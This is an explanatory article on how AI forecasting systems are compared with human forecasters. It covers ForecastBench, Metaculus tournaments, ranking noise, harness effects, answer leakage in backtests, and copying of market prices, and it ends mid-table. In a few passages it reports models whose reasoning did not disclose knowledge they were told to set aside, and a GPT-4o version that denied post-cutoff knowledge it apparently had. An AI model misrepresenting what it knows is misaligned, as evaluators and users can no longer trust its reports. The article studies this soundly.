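The July comparison had another difficulty, which is that the superforecasters and the new AI systems hadn't answered the same questions. Their average Brier scores therefore aren't directly comparable. The remedy in *An IRT forecasting model*, borrowed from the theory of school examinations, is to estimate the skill of the forecasters and the difficulty of the events together. ForecastBench does something similar for dataset questions. Its model treats each score as a sum:

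score of forecaster i on question j = skill effect of i + difficulty of j + chance

Software finds the skill and difficulty values that best fit all the scores at once. This works only if some forecasters have answered questions from more than one set, because their scores connect the sets.

In an invented example where lower scores are better, a human panel scores 0.10 on questions from 2024. An older AI model scores 0.14 on the same questions and 0.20 on questions from 2026, which suggests that the later questions are harder by 0.06. A new system scores 0.15 on the 2026 questions. Subtracting 0.06 gives it an adjusted score of 0.09, which ranks it just above the panel even though the two answered none of the same questions.

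The calculation depends on the older model being equally skilled in both years. But a model's knowledge goes out of date, which may be enough to make its forecasts worse. If 0.02 of its decline came from ageing, the later questions were harder by only 0.04, the new system's adjusted score is 0.11, and the panel is still ahead. An ageing model can therefore make new questions look harder than they are, and the adjustment then overstates the skill of every new system that answers them. Whether this happens on ForecastBench depends on how much the connecting models have aged. The benchmark reduces the problem by including the current value of the data series in each dataset question, but models still lack information about anything else that has changed.

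For market questions, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the Brier score of the market price. If the price implied a 90% chance and the event didn't happen, the market scored 0.81, so the question counts as very hard and other forecasters who missed it are penalised only slightly. This avoids relying on ageing models but makes the adjusted score depend on how accurate the market was.

These comparisons become less reliable every month because the superforecaster panel dates from July 2024. As time passes, more models are needed to link the old questions to the new ones, and an error in one link carries over to the next. GPT-4.5 already had no questions in common with the superforecasters. The panel's score also changed from 0.081 in October 2025 to 0.086 by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* in March 2026, although the superforecasters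 had made no new forecasts. That change equals a quarter of their earlier lead over GPT-4.5. Human forecasters may also have improved since 2024, partly by using AI themselves. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

FRI doesn't appear to have published results from its promised new superforecaster round by early December 2026. Good Judgment worries that repeating the old design would make the human forecasts more recent but leave the design's other problems unfixed. It would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

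### Fresh human forecasts on the same questions

The bot tournaments on Metaculus, part of its FutureEval project, need no adjustment for question difficulty because a team of bots and a team of Pro Forecasters answer the same questions in the same weeks. Metaculus ranks all the bots on questions the Pros don't see and puts the top ten on the team. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would reward luck on the questions used for the comparison. The team forecast is the median of the members' forecasts for yes/no questions and an average of their distributions for numerical ones.

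The scores below are average head-to-head scores, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The 95% interval gives the range of true average scores that fit the results reasonably well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
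| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The early scores show no progress, which Metaculus admits surprised it at the time. The gap between the bot team and the Pros then almost disappeared. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. In spring 2026, over 99 shared questions, it gave about 99%, with an interval of roughly 95% to 102%, so the results rule out a large human lead but not a small one. Good Judgment's reply to the parity claim quickly went out of date. It had quoted Metaculus as saying that the Pros led every tournament "by a large margin", which was true until Metaculus published the spring results in September.

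The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). It is closer to zero than the spring score but is no stronger as evidence of parity, because its interval is much wider. The interval in the table is approximate and derived from the two-sided p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. The one-point change between the two tournaments is well within what chance would produce.

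In spring the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions and were slightly better on a typical one. The average scores were still nearly even because the bots' wins were often larger, with the Pros doing badly on a minority of questions. With only 99 questions, the average can depend heavily on a few of them. The bots scored better than the Pros on numerical questions and worse on the other types, but the samples are too small to give much confidence in this pattern.

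Individual bots did worse than the team result suggests. When Metaculus ranked the Pros and the bots together as individuals for spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, four of the ten Pros did, and Wilson reports that bots took four of the top ten places.

Part of the explanation is that a median protects a team from one member's mistakes. Suppose a bot misreads the resolution criteria and gives 5% to an outcome that other forecasters put at 80%. If the outcome happens, the bot scores 277 points lower than each of them (100 × ln(0.05/0.80)). That lowers its average over 99 questions by 2.8 points, more than the difference between the teams in spring. If nine other bots read the criteria correctly, the team's median barely changes. The best bot on its own scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

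The Pros, however, could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments, so a Pro who had misunderstood the criteria would probably learn this from someone else. Each Pro's forecast therefore already had some of the benefit of a team, which the bots gained only when Metaculus combined their answers. This makes the individual ranking a bit unfair to the bots. The ranking is still useful in practice, because someone who subscribes to a single AI forecaster gets that bot's mistakes without a median to filter them out.

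The Pros also had more time, with three days for each question, while the bots had only the last ninety minutes of that period. This was probably a small handicap because bots work fast, and starting late helped them catch news that a Pro who forecast on the first day and didn't come back would have missed. The tournament compares accuracy without accounting for time or cost, and the bots are much cheaper. In autumn 2025, the makers of the top fifteen prize-winning bots spent about $1.40 per question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes.

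Adding more bots eventually stops helping. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten, because the weaker bots pulled the median away from good forecasts. The parity result on Metaculus therefore applies to ten carefully selected bots, not to AI forecasters in general.

### First place in the Metaculus Cup

The most widely reported success came in the Metaculus Cup, which runs three times a year and attracts hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the summer Cup. Hindustan Times reported that it was the first time an AI system had won. In the spring Cup, people had taken the top two places and Preseen's system had come third. Metaculus (2026) scheduled the autumn Cup to run from 28 August 2026 until 1 January 2027.

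A rank is weaker evidence of skill than an average score with an interval around it, because ranks can change quickly when entrants have similar scores. Sixteen days before the summer Cup ended, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduced a leaderboard with bots in first, fourth and fifth place. The leader had 661 points and the next four had between 533 and 621. Questions that resolved in the last two weeks moved an AI system up to second place and people down to third and fourth.

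A Cup has only about fifty questions. The spring bot tournament had 297, and Metaculus still couldn't confidently tell the winner from the bot in tenth place, because the top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 and their intervals were about 8.5 points wide. If scores varied as much from question to question in a Cup, the intervals would be about 21 points wide.

Related questions make the effective sample smaller still. If n questions have outcomes that make a forecaster's scores rise and fall together, with an average correlation of r, the average score is only as precise as one from

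n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. For 50 questions and a correlation of just 0.1, that is between 8 and 9. Correlation reduces the precision of an average score too, but analysts can widen the interval to account for it. Nobody attaches an interval to "first place".

The number of entrants adds to the problem. Suppose 500 forecasters enter a contest and 499 of them are equally skilled. The other is better by one standard deviation, meaning the typical amount by which luck changes a final score. That forecaster will finish first only about 3% of the time, because at least one of the other 499 will usually be lucky enough to score higher. So the winner of a large contest is probably skilled, but has almost certainly been lucky too. A company can also improve its chances by entering more than one bot, as Preseen did in the spring bot tournament.

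Contests also reward exaggerated forecasts. The Cup's $5,000 prize pool is fairly small and is shared in proportion to points, but a startup looking for customers would gain much more from the publicity of first place than from the money. There's no evidence that the leading bots exaggerated their forecasts to win, but the ranking alone couldn't show whether they did.

A forecaster's rank also depends on who else is counted. One of Metaculus's bots finished 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes this as the top 3% of 1,130 people, but the bot was slightly below the middle of the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Answering fewer questions can also lower a forecaster's rank. FutureSearch's bot came 41st in the spring bot tournament after answering 51 questions, although its average score would have put it in the top five.

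Results from other contests make the Cup results more convincing. The three bots in the top five on de Neufville's leaderboard were laertes, cassi and manticAI. All three had also done well in the spring bot tournament, where manticAI came fourth, cassi sixth, and laertes qualified for the bot team. The two contests used different questions in different months, so the same three bots are unlikely to have been lucky both times.

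### A record belongs to a model and its harness

The top entrants are language models inside a harness, though news reports often describe these results as a contest between people and "AI". In autumn 2025, the top five bots in the Metaculus tournament beat a simple bot using the same kind of model by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. The best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good harness improves scores by about as much as nine months of model progress.

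The best of Metaculus's own simple bots in each period, all of which share one standard prompt, finished second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that autumn, and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. The simple bots kept getting newer models, but other developers had learned to do more with those models. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found that the harness makes a much larger difference once everybody uses a leading model.

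A good harness can be simple. Cassi and xAI tied for second place on ForecastBench in January with very different systems. xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, search tools and a program for calculations, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's system used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 models. It broke each question into smaller ones, searched for current information, removed anything irrelevant or out of date, collected forecasts from both models, and had another model examine the reasoning before settling on an answer. On market questions, it also let a model revise any forecast that differed greatly from the market price. Bastani and colleagues report that this step alone improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, at a time when the gap to the superforecasters was 0.017.

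Even the settings of a single model can affect its forecasting score. In the spring tournament, Metaculus entered OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at two levels of reasoning effort, with the same prompt and news source. This setting controls how much the model works through before answering. The high-effort bot averaged 11.3 points against Metaculus's other simple bots, while the standard one averaged 4.6. The high-effort bot also scored higher in all seven other pairs Metaculus tested.

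A low score can also come from a programming error. The maker of nostreambot, the best bot with publicly available code in spring, found that it had lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake with units, and about 150 by missing ten questions. Neither loss reflects the language model's ability to forecast. Published scores measure a model together with its harness, so none of them is an upper limit on what the model can do. A safety assessor who sees a model score badly in a simple harness should expect it to do better with more searching, more attempts or more careful software.

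High scores also need careful interpretation. Hindustan Times reports that Mantic gives its system paywalled data and that Preseen is trying to score news pundits' past accuracy to decide which ones its system should use. If such a system does well, the result is partly due to the data, and the same model might do much worse without it. Developers may also change their bots during a tournament, for example by switching to a newer model, so one bot's record can contain forecasts from several different systems. Predicting how a bot will do next year therefore requires knowing which version produced the score.

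### How close the best humans are to the limit

Parity with the best humans would mean something different if those humans were already about as accurate as anybody could be. Suppose q is the best probability that anyone could work out for an event from the information available at the time. A forecaster who gives probability p can then expect a Brier score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the unpredictable part, and the second is avoidable error.

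Nobody knows how large the unpredictable part of the scores is on ForecastBench, but its size greatly affects what they mean. In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. If the unpredictable part averaged 0.07, the superforecasters' avoidable error was 0.011 and the model's was 0.031, nearly three times as much. If it averaged 0.03, the figures were 0.051 and 0.071, and the model's error was only 1.4 times as large. An AI system that matched the superforecasters would have little room left to improve in the first case, but could still improve well beyond them in the second.

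Daniel Reeves thinks the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Scott Alexander explains Reeves's argument and replies to it in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* In 2010 Reeves and his colleagues compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football games and cinema box-office receipts. The markets drew on their traders' knowledge and judgement, but their errors were only 3% smaller than the simple model's for football and 6% smaller for films. If that extra knowledge and judgement improves accuracy so little, most of the remaining error may be chance, and AI systems would level off at or slightly above the best humans.

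Alexander replies that the gains look small because the simple football model Reeves used for comparison already included each team's record and which team was playing at home. That model beat one based only on home advantage by 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4. On this measure, the market's extra information helped half as much as knowing how good the two teams were. Sports leagues also try hard to keep games uncertain, for example by capping what teams may spend on players. World politics has no such rule, so many political questions are much easier to predict.

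Reeves and his colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the test on games between a winning team and a losing one, which made up 37% of their data. The markets still had only a small advantage, with errors of 13.0 and 13.2 against the simple model's 13.5. Alexander isn't convinced, because people do much better on other subjects. Good forecasters beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points in the sports data, whereas Pro Forecasters on Metaculus beat it by 0.13.

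That comparison shows that the football results can't set a limit on forecasting accuracy in politics, but it doesn't show how much forecasts could still improve. The Pros' lead of 0.13 over a constant 50% forecast measures only the predictability they have already found, which could be nearly all of what exists or only half.

To estimate the rest, Alexander uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0, the best AI forecaster about 30, professional human forecasters about 35 and perfect foresight 100. He then supposes that AI systems will eventually surpass humans by a margin already seen elsewhere. If they do so by as much as markets surpassed simple models in Reeves's study, they would reach 56. If they do so by as much as Samotsvety, a particularly successful team, surpassed ordinary superforecasters, they would reach 65. Chess programs surpass human players by much more, and a similar margin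 would bring AI forecasters to about 85.

These numbers are easier to understand as market prices. Alexander calculates that if skilled traders had put the chance of an event at 50%, and the event was going to happen, AI systems at the three levels would give probabilities averaging 54%, 56% and 62%. He puts the chance that AI systems will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%, but says he guessed some of the values on the scale and relied on AI for some of the arithmetic. The analogies are weaker. Chess has no hidden information or randomness, so a program can keep improving by calculating further, whereas some of the information that would settle a political question doesn't exist yet when the forecaster has to answer.

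The limit on forecasting accuracy also differs between questions. Alexander suggests that someone who deeply understands AI and economics could know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, but that no amount of understanding would predict the winner of an evenly matched football game. A tie on questions decided mostly by chance is therefore poor evidence of equal skill, because even a much better forecaster would have had little opportunity to score higher.

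Future scores should help to settle the disagreement, since a forecaster at the limit can't keep improving on similar questions. The bot team on Metaculus gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then one more by summer. That small gain is roughly what Reeves would expect if both teams were close to the limit, but it is also consistent with a season of ordinary progress, given a margin of error of about six points either way.

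## Whether tests on past questions leak the answers

A developer who changes a forecasting bot and enters it in a live tournament may wait months to learn whether the change helped. A backtest on thousands of resolved questions can show this the same day.

A score on past questions is meaningful only if no information from after the forecast date reaches the system. Paleka and colleagues warn that such information can leak in through the model's training, its searches or the choice of questions.

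### Outcomes in the training data

News from late 2024 reports who won that year's American presidential election, so asking a language model trained on that news to forecast the winner tests its memory. Answers can leak even if the benchmark question doesn't appear in the training data. For example, a model asked whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023 could benefit from any later article that mentions the country's recovery.

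The usual precaution is to use only questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, the stated end date of its training data. But developers publish this date to warn users about outdated answers, and it doesn't guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing about anything after that. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. The model may have made a lucky guess, because newspapers had already discussed a November meeting in October.

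A stated cutoff may also cover only the main phase of training, while later training on users' preferences adds newer information. The standing instructions a company gives its chatbot can also contain information about events after the cutoff. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date as a strict limit. Either choice leaves fewer usable questions, and their number is already shrinking because cutoffs have moved closer to release dates and new models appear more often. A model whose data ended six months ago can only be tested on questions that resolved in those six months, which excludes forecasts made further ahead than that.

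### Searches with a date limit

Tests on past questions usually let the model search for news, and many search engines can exclude pages published after a chosen date. However, a page can keep its original publication date after it is updated. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January–September of that year. One result had a January date but mentioned the prize.

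*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from a laboratory at the investment firm Bridgewater, gives similar examples. A search service asked about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a date limit of 21 July 2024, returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on the page. A search about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi with the same limit returned the current version of a Wikipedia page, which included his results from 2025.

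Search engines can also leak later information through their ranking of old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. A search engine in 2019 would have been unlikely to connect that article with the date, because the connection became strong only after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A filter that looks for later facts won't catch this leak, because the article contains none.

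Filtering out pages that leak answers can make a backtest easier. Suppose a news page reported that a merger was nearly certain, then changed after the merger failed. Deleting the page removes the leaked answer, but also the original report, which would have misled a forecaster at the time.

### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest can leak answers because it includes only questions that have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visit from a time traveller. If a traveller from 2035 already knows whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know that it was no. Someone who knew in 2025 that they were taking a backtest could reason the same way about "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had already resolved, the answer must be No.

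A backtest leaks the answer to a question that could have been resolved only one way by the time of the test. For example, one widely used dataset includes the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" can't be confirmed until 2036, so if the question is already resolved, the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had this problem, as did at least 10% in a later dataset. The solution is to use only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the backtest.

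Questions written from old news articles tend to resolve Yes, because newspapers report things that happen, and many are so specific that nobody would have asked them in advance. One asked whether somebody would discover a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from the same dataset, without giving it any news. It answered over 80% of the yes/no questions correctly, when guessing would have scored 50%, but only 55% of Metaculus questions. The model had learned how the dataset's questions were written, which doesn't help predict the future.

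### Two claims of human-level skill

*Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The bot used GPT-4o and searched for articles published before a set date. On 177 resolved questions from Metaculus, its Brier score was 0.0934 and the human crowd's was 0.0952.

The lead of 0.0018 adds up to about 0.32 over all 177 questions. Saying 80% instead of 50% about a single event that doesn't happen costs more than that. The bot was also ahead only after Platt scaling, a correction that changes each probability p to

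pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

When a is greater than 1, the correction moves probabilities away from 50%, which helps a forecaster that is too cautious. With a = 1.73, for example, 70% becomes 81%. Without the correction, the bot scored 0.0999, which was worse than the crowd. The correction was not applied to the crowd's forecasts, although averages of many people's forecasts are often too cautious as well.

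Danny Halawi, a co-author of ForecastBench, then ran the published code on 324 new questions. He reported in the LessWrong discussion *ai forecasting bots incoming* that the bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. He also found that GPT-4o could name Mike Johnson as the new Speaker of the House of Representatives, although Johnson was elected at the very end of the model's supposed training period. That election was the subject of a Metaculus question. The new questions were harder for the crowd too, and the failure to replicate doesn't show how much of the original result came from leakage, but it leaves very little support for calling the bot superhuman. The startup FutureSearch criticised this claim and three similar ones in *contra papers claiming superhuman ai forecasting*, while disclosing that such a simple bot would make much of the company's work obsolete.

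Alur and colleagues made a more careful case with a system in which ten agents search and forecast independently, a supervisor model investigates their disagreements, and Platt scaling adjusts the result. They tested it on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024 that superforecasters had answered at the time. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, with a p-value of 0.15. Because both answered the same questions, the comparison needed no adjustment for difficulty. They also applied Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts, using the parameter value that helped them most, and the system still scored slightly better.

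To measure leakage, Alur and colleagues had a language model check 4,411 search results for information from after the forecast date, and it flagged 236. People then checked a sample of 502 results and found that the model had correctly flagged 16 leaks, missed 9 and wrongly flagged 65 others. From these figures, the researchers estimated that 1.65% of all search results contained leaked information.

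The true share of results that contain leaks may be closer to 3%. About 16% of the results in the hand-checked sample were flagged, compared with 5% of the full set, so the model probably caught a larger share of the leaks in the sample than in the full set. Of the 421 unflagged results in the sample, 9 contained leaks. Applying that rate to the 4,175 unflagged results in the full set gives about 89 missed leaks, rather than the 26 that Alur and colleagues estimated.

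Both figures are small, and removing every flagged result changed the Brier score by only 0.0002. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags changed it by 0.0007, much less than the system's lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters. These checks suggest that the leaks the model flagged had little effect, but they don't account for the leaks it missed.

It is also unclear when the training data ends for OpenAI's o3, the model inside the system. The report gives both October 2023 and 31 May 2024 as the cutoff. The first questions resolved in late July 2024, so the later cutoff would leave only about two months between the end of the training data and the first resolutions.

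In another backtest in the same report, OpenAI's open model OSS-120b scored 0.108 on a separate set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, apparently beating the market's 0.111. But 17% of its searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions, and Alur and colleagues dismissed the score as "a mirage". The amount of leakage therefore depends on which model is searching, so a low rate for one model is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

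Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025, where answers could not leak. On 64 markets that closed within days, their system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show which was better. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always saying 50%. The live test is good evidence that the system can forecast, but it can't confirm that the system matches superforecasters, because none took part. In January 2026, superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI systems on the live version of ForecastBench. Those were different systems, so this doesn't prove that the backtest overstated the skill of Alur and colleagues' system.

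### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model could ignore everything it had learned about events after a given date, developers could test it on decades of old questions. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this when instructed to. They gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before all the models' cutoffs, and the rest had resolved after them. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups.

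Without the instruction, the models did far better on the older questions. The instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contained so many articles about elections and wars. The older questions weren't much easier. In the first two weeks after each question opened, people on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones.

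Reading the models' reasoning was a poor way to find leaks. In one obvious case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, cited parliamentary votes from that year, and answered 100%. But an automatic check found no forbidden information in over 98% of the written reasoning, and the models still did better on older questions. Models trained to reason at length had the least forbidden information in their reasoning but the largest remaining advantage on older questions, 0.086 Brier points compared with 0.064 for the others.

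In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by 2024. It estimated a 10–20% chance based on past wars, then gave a final answer of 4%. Its response doesn't show whether knowledge of the outcome influenced it or whether it adjusted sensibly for a war that showed no sign of ending.

Some of the advantage may not come from leaked answers. A model that uses what it learned about the world in 2024 to answer a question asked that autumn violates the instruction, but a human forecaster at the time would have known the same things. The experiment clearly shows that the instruction fails, but it is weaker evidence of how much an ordinary backtest would overstate forecasting skill. Li and colleagues tested only prompts, and methods that alter the model itself might work better.

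### Measuring the leak

Auditors usually compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and suspect leakage if the earlier scores are better. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied this check to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did better on the older of these questions, by up to 0.061, although they couldn't have memorised any of the answers. A model has fresher background knowledge about events close to its cutoff, which affects its scores in the same way as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish fresher knowledge from leakage, however many questions there are. (Stadie also worked on the AIA Forecaster.)

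They also show that a small leak can do a lot of damage. Suppose a model would honestly give 40% to an event that happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100%, it becomes 70% and scores 0.09. Half the movement has removed three quarters of the error. In general, if b is the honest Brier score and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the score improves by

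b × w(2 − w)

The improvement is largest when b is large, so leakage helps most on surprising events, which should be the hardest test of a forecaster.

Zhang and Stadie estimate the leak in two ways, one of which is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff. A jump would suggest memorised outcomes, because these stop at the cutoff, while background knowledge should become outdated gradually. The method assumes that the stated cutoff is right to within about a month and that nothing else changes abruptly there.

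The other method uses a second model that can't have seen any of the answers. In an invented example, the model under test scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.17 on later ones, a difference of 0.05. The clean model scores 0.16 and 0.19 on the same two groups, a difference of 0.03, which must come from ageing knowledge or harder questions. The remaining 0.02 is leakage, and adding it to 0.12 gives an adjusted score of 0.14 on the older questions. The correction assumes that, without leakage, both models' accuracy would change by the same amount. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model, they estimated a leak of 0.055, but they found no significant leak with a better-matched model.

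To check their methods against a known amount of leakage, the researchers trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes of forecasting questions. A single document about a question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The first method correctly found a jump at the artificial cutoff, but it estimated an average improvement of 0.052 when the true figure was 0.024. Most of the outcomes in the documents were No, which made the model lean towards No on later questions and do worse on them, and the method counted this decline as leakage. An auditor can therefore use a jump as a warning, but subtracting it from a score could overcorrect by a factor of two.

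Tests on real models mostly found no evidence of leaked answers. Four leading models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with clean models. A separate comparison with live forecasts from older OpenAI models found a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. That is nearly four times the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025, but only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff.

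These comparisons could reliably detect only leaks of roughly 0.05 or more, so the negative results don't prove that the backtests were clean. The AIA Forecaster's lead over superforecasters was 0.0034, so a leak much too small for this method to find could have produced it. The method applies to models without search, and would need to be combined with a separate check of search results for models that use it.

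### What a backtest is still good for

A backtest can be useful for comparing two versions of a system even if leakage inflates both scores. The comparison is most reliable when leakage helps both versions equally. It won't if only one can search or if one is better at finding leaked pages. Giving every system the same frozen archive of saved pages removes much of this difference.

*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes Bench to the Future, a benchmark that pairs resolved questions with evidence collected in advance. *FutureSim* (2026) instead replays the news day by day. Its 330 questions resolved between January and March 2026, after the cutoffs of the models it tests, and the models can open only articles dated on or before the simulated day.

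The disadvantage is that a system can't find anything the archive's creators didn't save, so a bot that is unusually good at finding obscure sources will look no better than one that reads only prominent ones. If the creators choose pages after learning the outcome, their choice can also leak it, as a search engine's ranking can. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) introduces FABench, an archive that tries to avoid the limits of a small collection and can produce new questions as older ones become unusable. On about a quarter of its current 287 questions, systems built on eight leading models did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast.

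Some developers who rely on backtests have also done well in live forecasting. Mantic, whose bot came fourth in the spring 2026 tournament on Metaculus, uses backtests to choose between designs. Lightning Rod trained a model called Foresight-32B on past questions, and it later ranked first in live sports forecasting on Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark. These successes show that backtesting is compatible with real skill, but not how well backtest scores predict live ones, because developers have little reason to publicise a system that did well in a backtest and then failed live. Bots whose makers don't backtest have also been competitive.

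Live tests can be fairly quick for short-range questions. The system in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) entered three weekly rounds of FutureX, a live benchmark that returns results after about two weeks. For a separate comparison on ForecastBench, the researchers discarded every forecast that a system completed after the submission deadline, in case it had found the outcome while searching.

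### Comparing backtest scores with live scores

A direct test would use a few dozen systems that their developers agree not to change. The organisers would backtest each system and publish the scores before the same systems began a live tournament. The results would show whether the systems that did best in the backtest also did best live, and how much the scores fell.

Lower scores on live questions might only mean that those questions were harder. To check this, the organisers should have the systems answer the same questions again as a backtest after they resolve, with searches limited to the original forecast dates. The questions, models and harnesses would be the same, so any consistent improvement would have to come from information that leaked through search. Repeating the backtest with a newer model from the same family, trained after the questions resolved, would help measure leakage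 through training, provided the organisers allowed for the newer model's greater skill.

The test would need about 800 independent questions to reliably detect an average leak of 0.01, if a system's live and repeated scores on the same question typically differ by 0.1. ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks, though many are related, and it already keeps the original live forecasts.

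If leakage raised all the systems' scores by about the same amount, developers could still use backtests to choose between designs. But they couldn't use backtests to claim that the systems forecast as well as people who made their predictions before the outcomes were known, because only the systems' scores would be inflated.

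## Whether AI forecasts add anything to the market price

A live test keeps the outcome from leaking, but a system can still look up someone else's forecast. Prediction markets publish a price for every open question, and ForecastBench includes that price in the market questions it sends to entrants on its main leaderboard. A system that repeats a good price will score almost as well as a skilled forecaster.

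Some models came close to copying the market price. Bastani and colleagues report that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. At the time it was the best model on market questions, although ForecastBench had already tested several newer ones.

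Repeating the market price is a legitimate and sensible strategy for anyone who only needs a good probability. GPT-4.5 used a weaker version of it, because the prices in its prompt were about ten days old by the deadline and a system with web access could have found newer ones. But a system that repeats the price adds nothing for a customer, who can read the price for free. A safety assessor also learns very little from the repeated price about whether the model could have estimated the probability without it.

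A forecast can closely match the market price without being copied from it, since two good forecasters will often agree. Dominus found that one anonymous ForecastBench entrant was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts. But about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where most competent forecasters would be close to the price anyway.

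### Subtracting the market's score

One way to check whether a forecaster improves on the price is to score the price as if it were a rival forecaster. If the forecast is p, the price is m and the outcome is o, the relative score is

(p − o)² − (m − o)²

averaged over all the questions. A negative score means that the forecaster did better than the market, and a forecaster who repeats the price scores exactly zero.

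If q is again the best probability anyone could work out, the unpredictable part of the Brier score is the same for the forecaster and the market. It cancels, which leaves an expected relative score of

(p − q)² − (m − q)²

The forecaster therefore gains only on questions where its forecast is closer to q than the price is. If the price already equals q, the forecaster can at best tie.

By August 2026, 57 of the market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024 had resolved. On these questions, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters a relative score of −0.0173. Leads over a busy market look small on the Brier scale, and *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes another benchmark for AI forecasters, puts the realistic range at about 0.01 to 0.03. If the superforecasters had found the best possible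 probability every time, a lead of 0.0173 would mean that prices were typically wrong by about 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.0173), which is a large error for a market.

ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's, but its leaderboard doesn't show the difference directly. The benchmark first adds back the market's average score on all resolved market questions, which was 0.0769 in August, and then converts the total to the Brier Index. The superforecasters' average difference was −0.0173, which gives a total of 0.0596 and an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6.

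The same steps give the score a forecaster would get by repeating the market price. ForecastBench itself runs the baseline models in the last two rows, and their relative scores are back-calculated from the published index.

| Forecaster | Relative score | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.022 | 76.6 |
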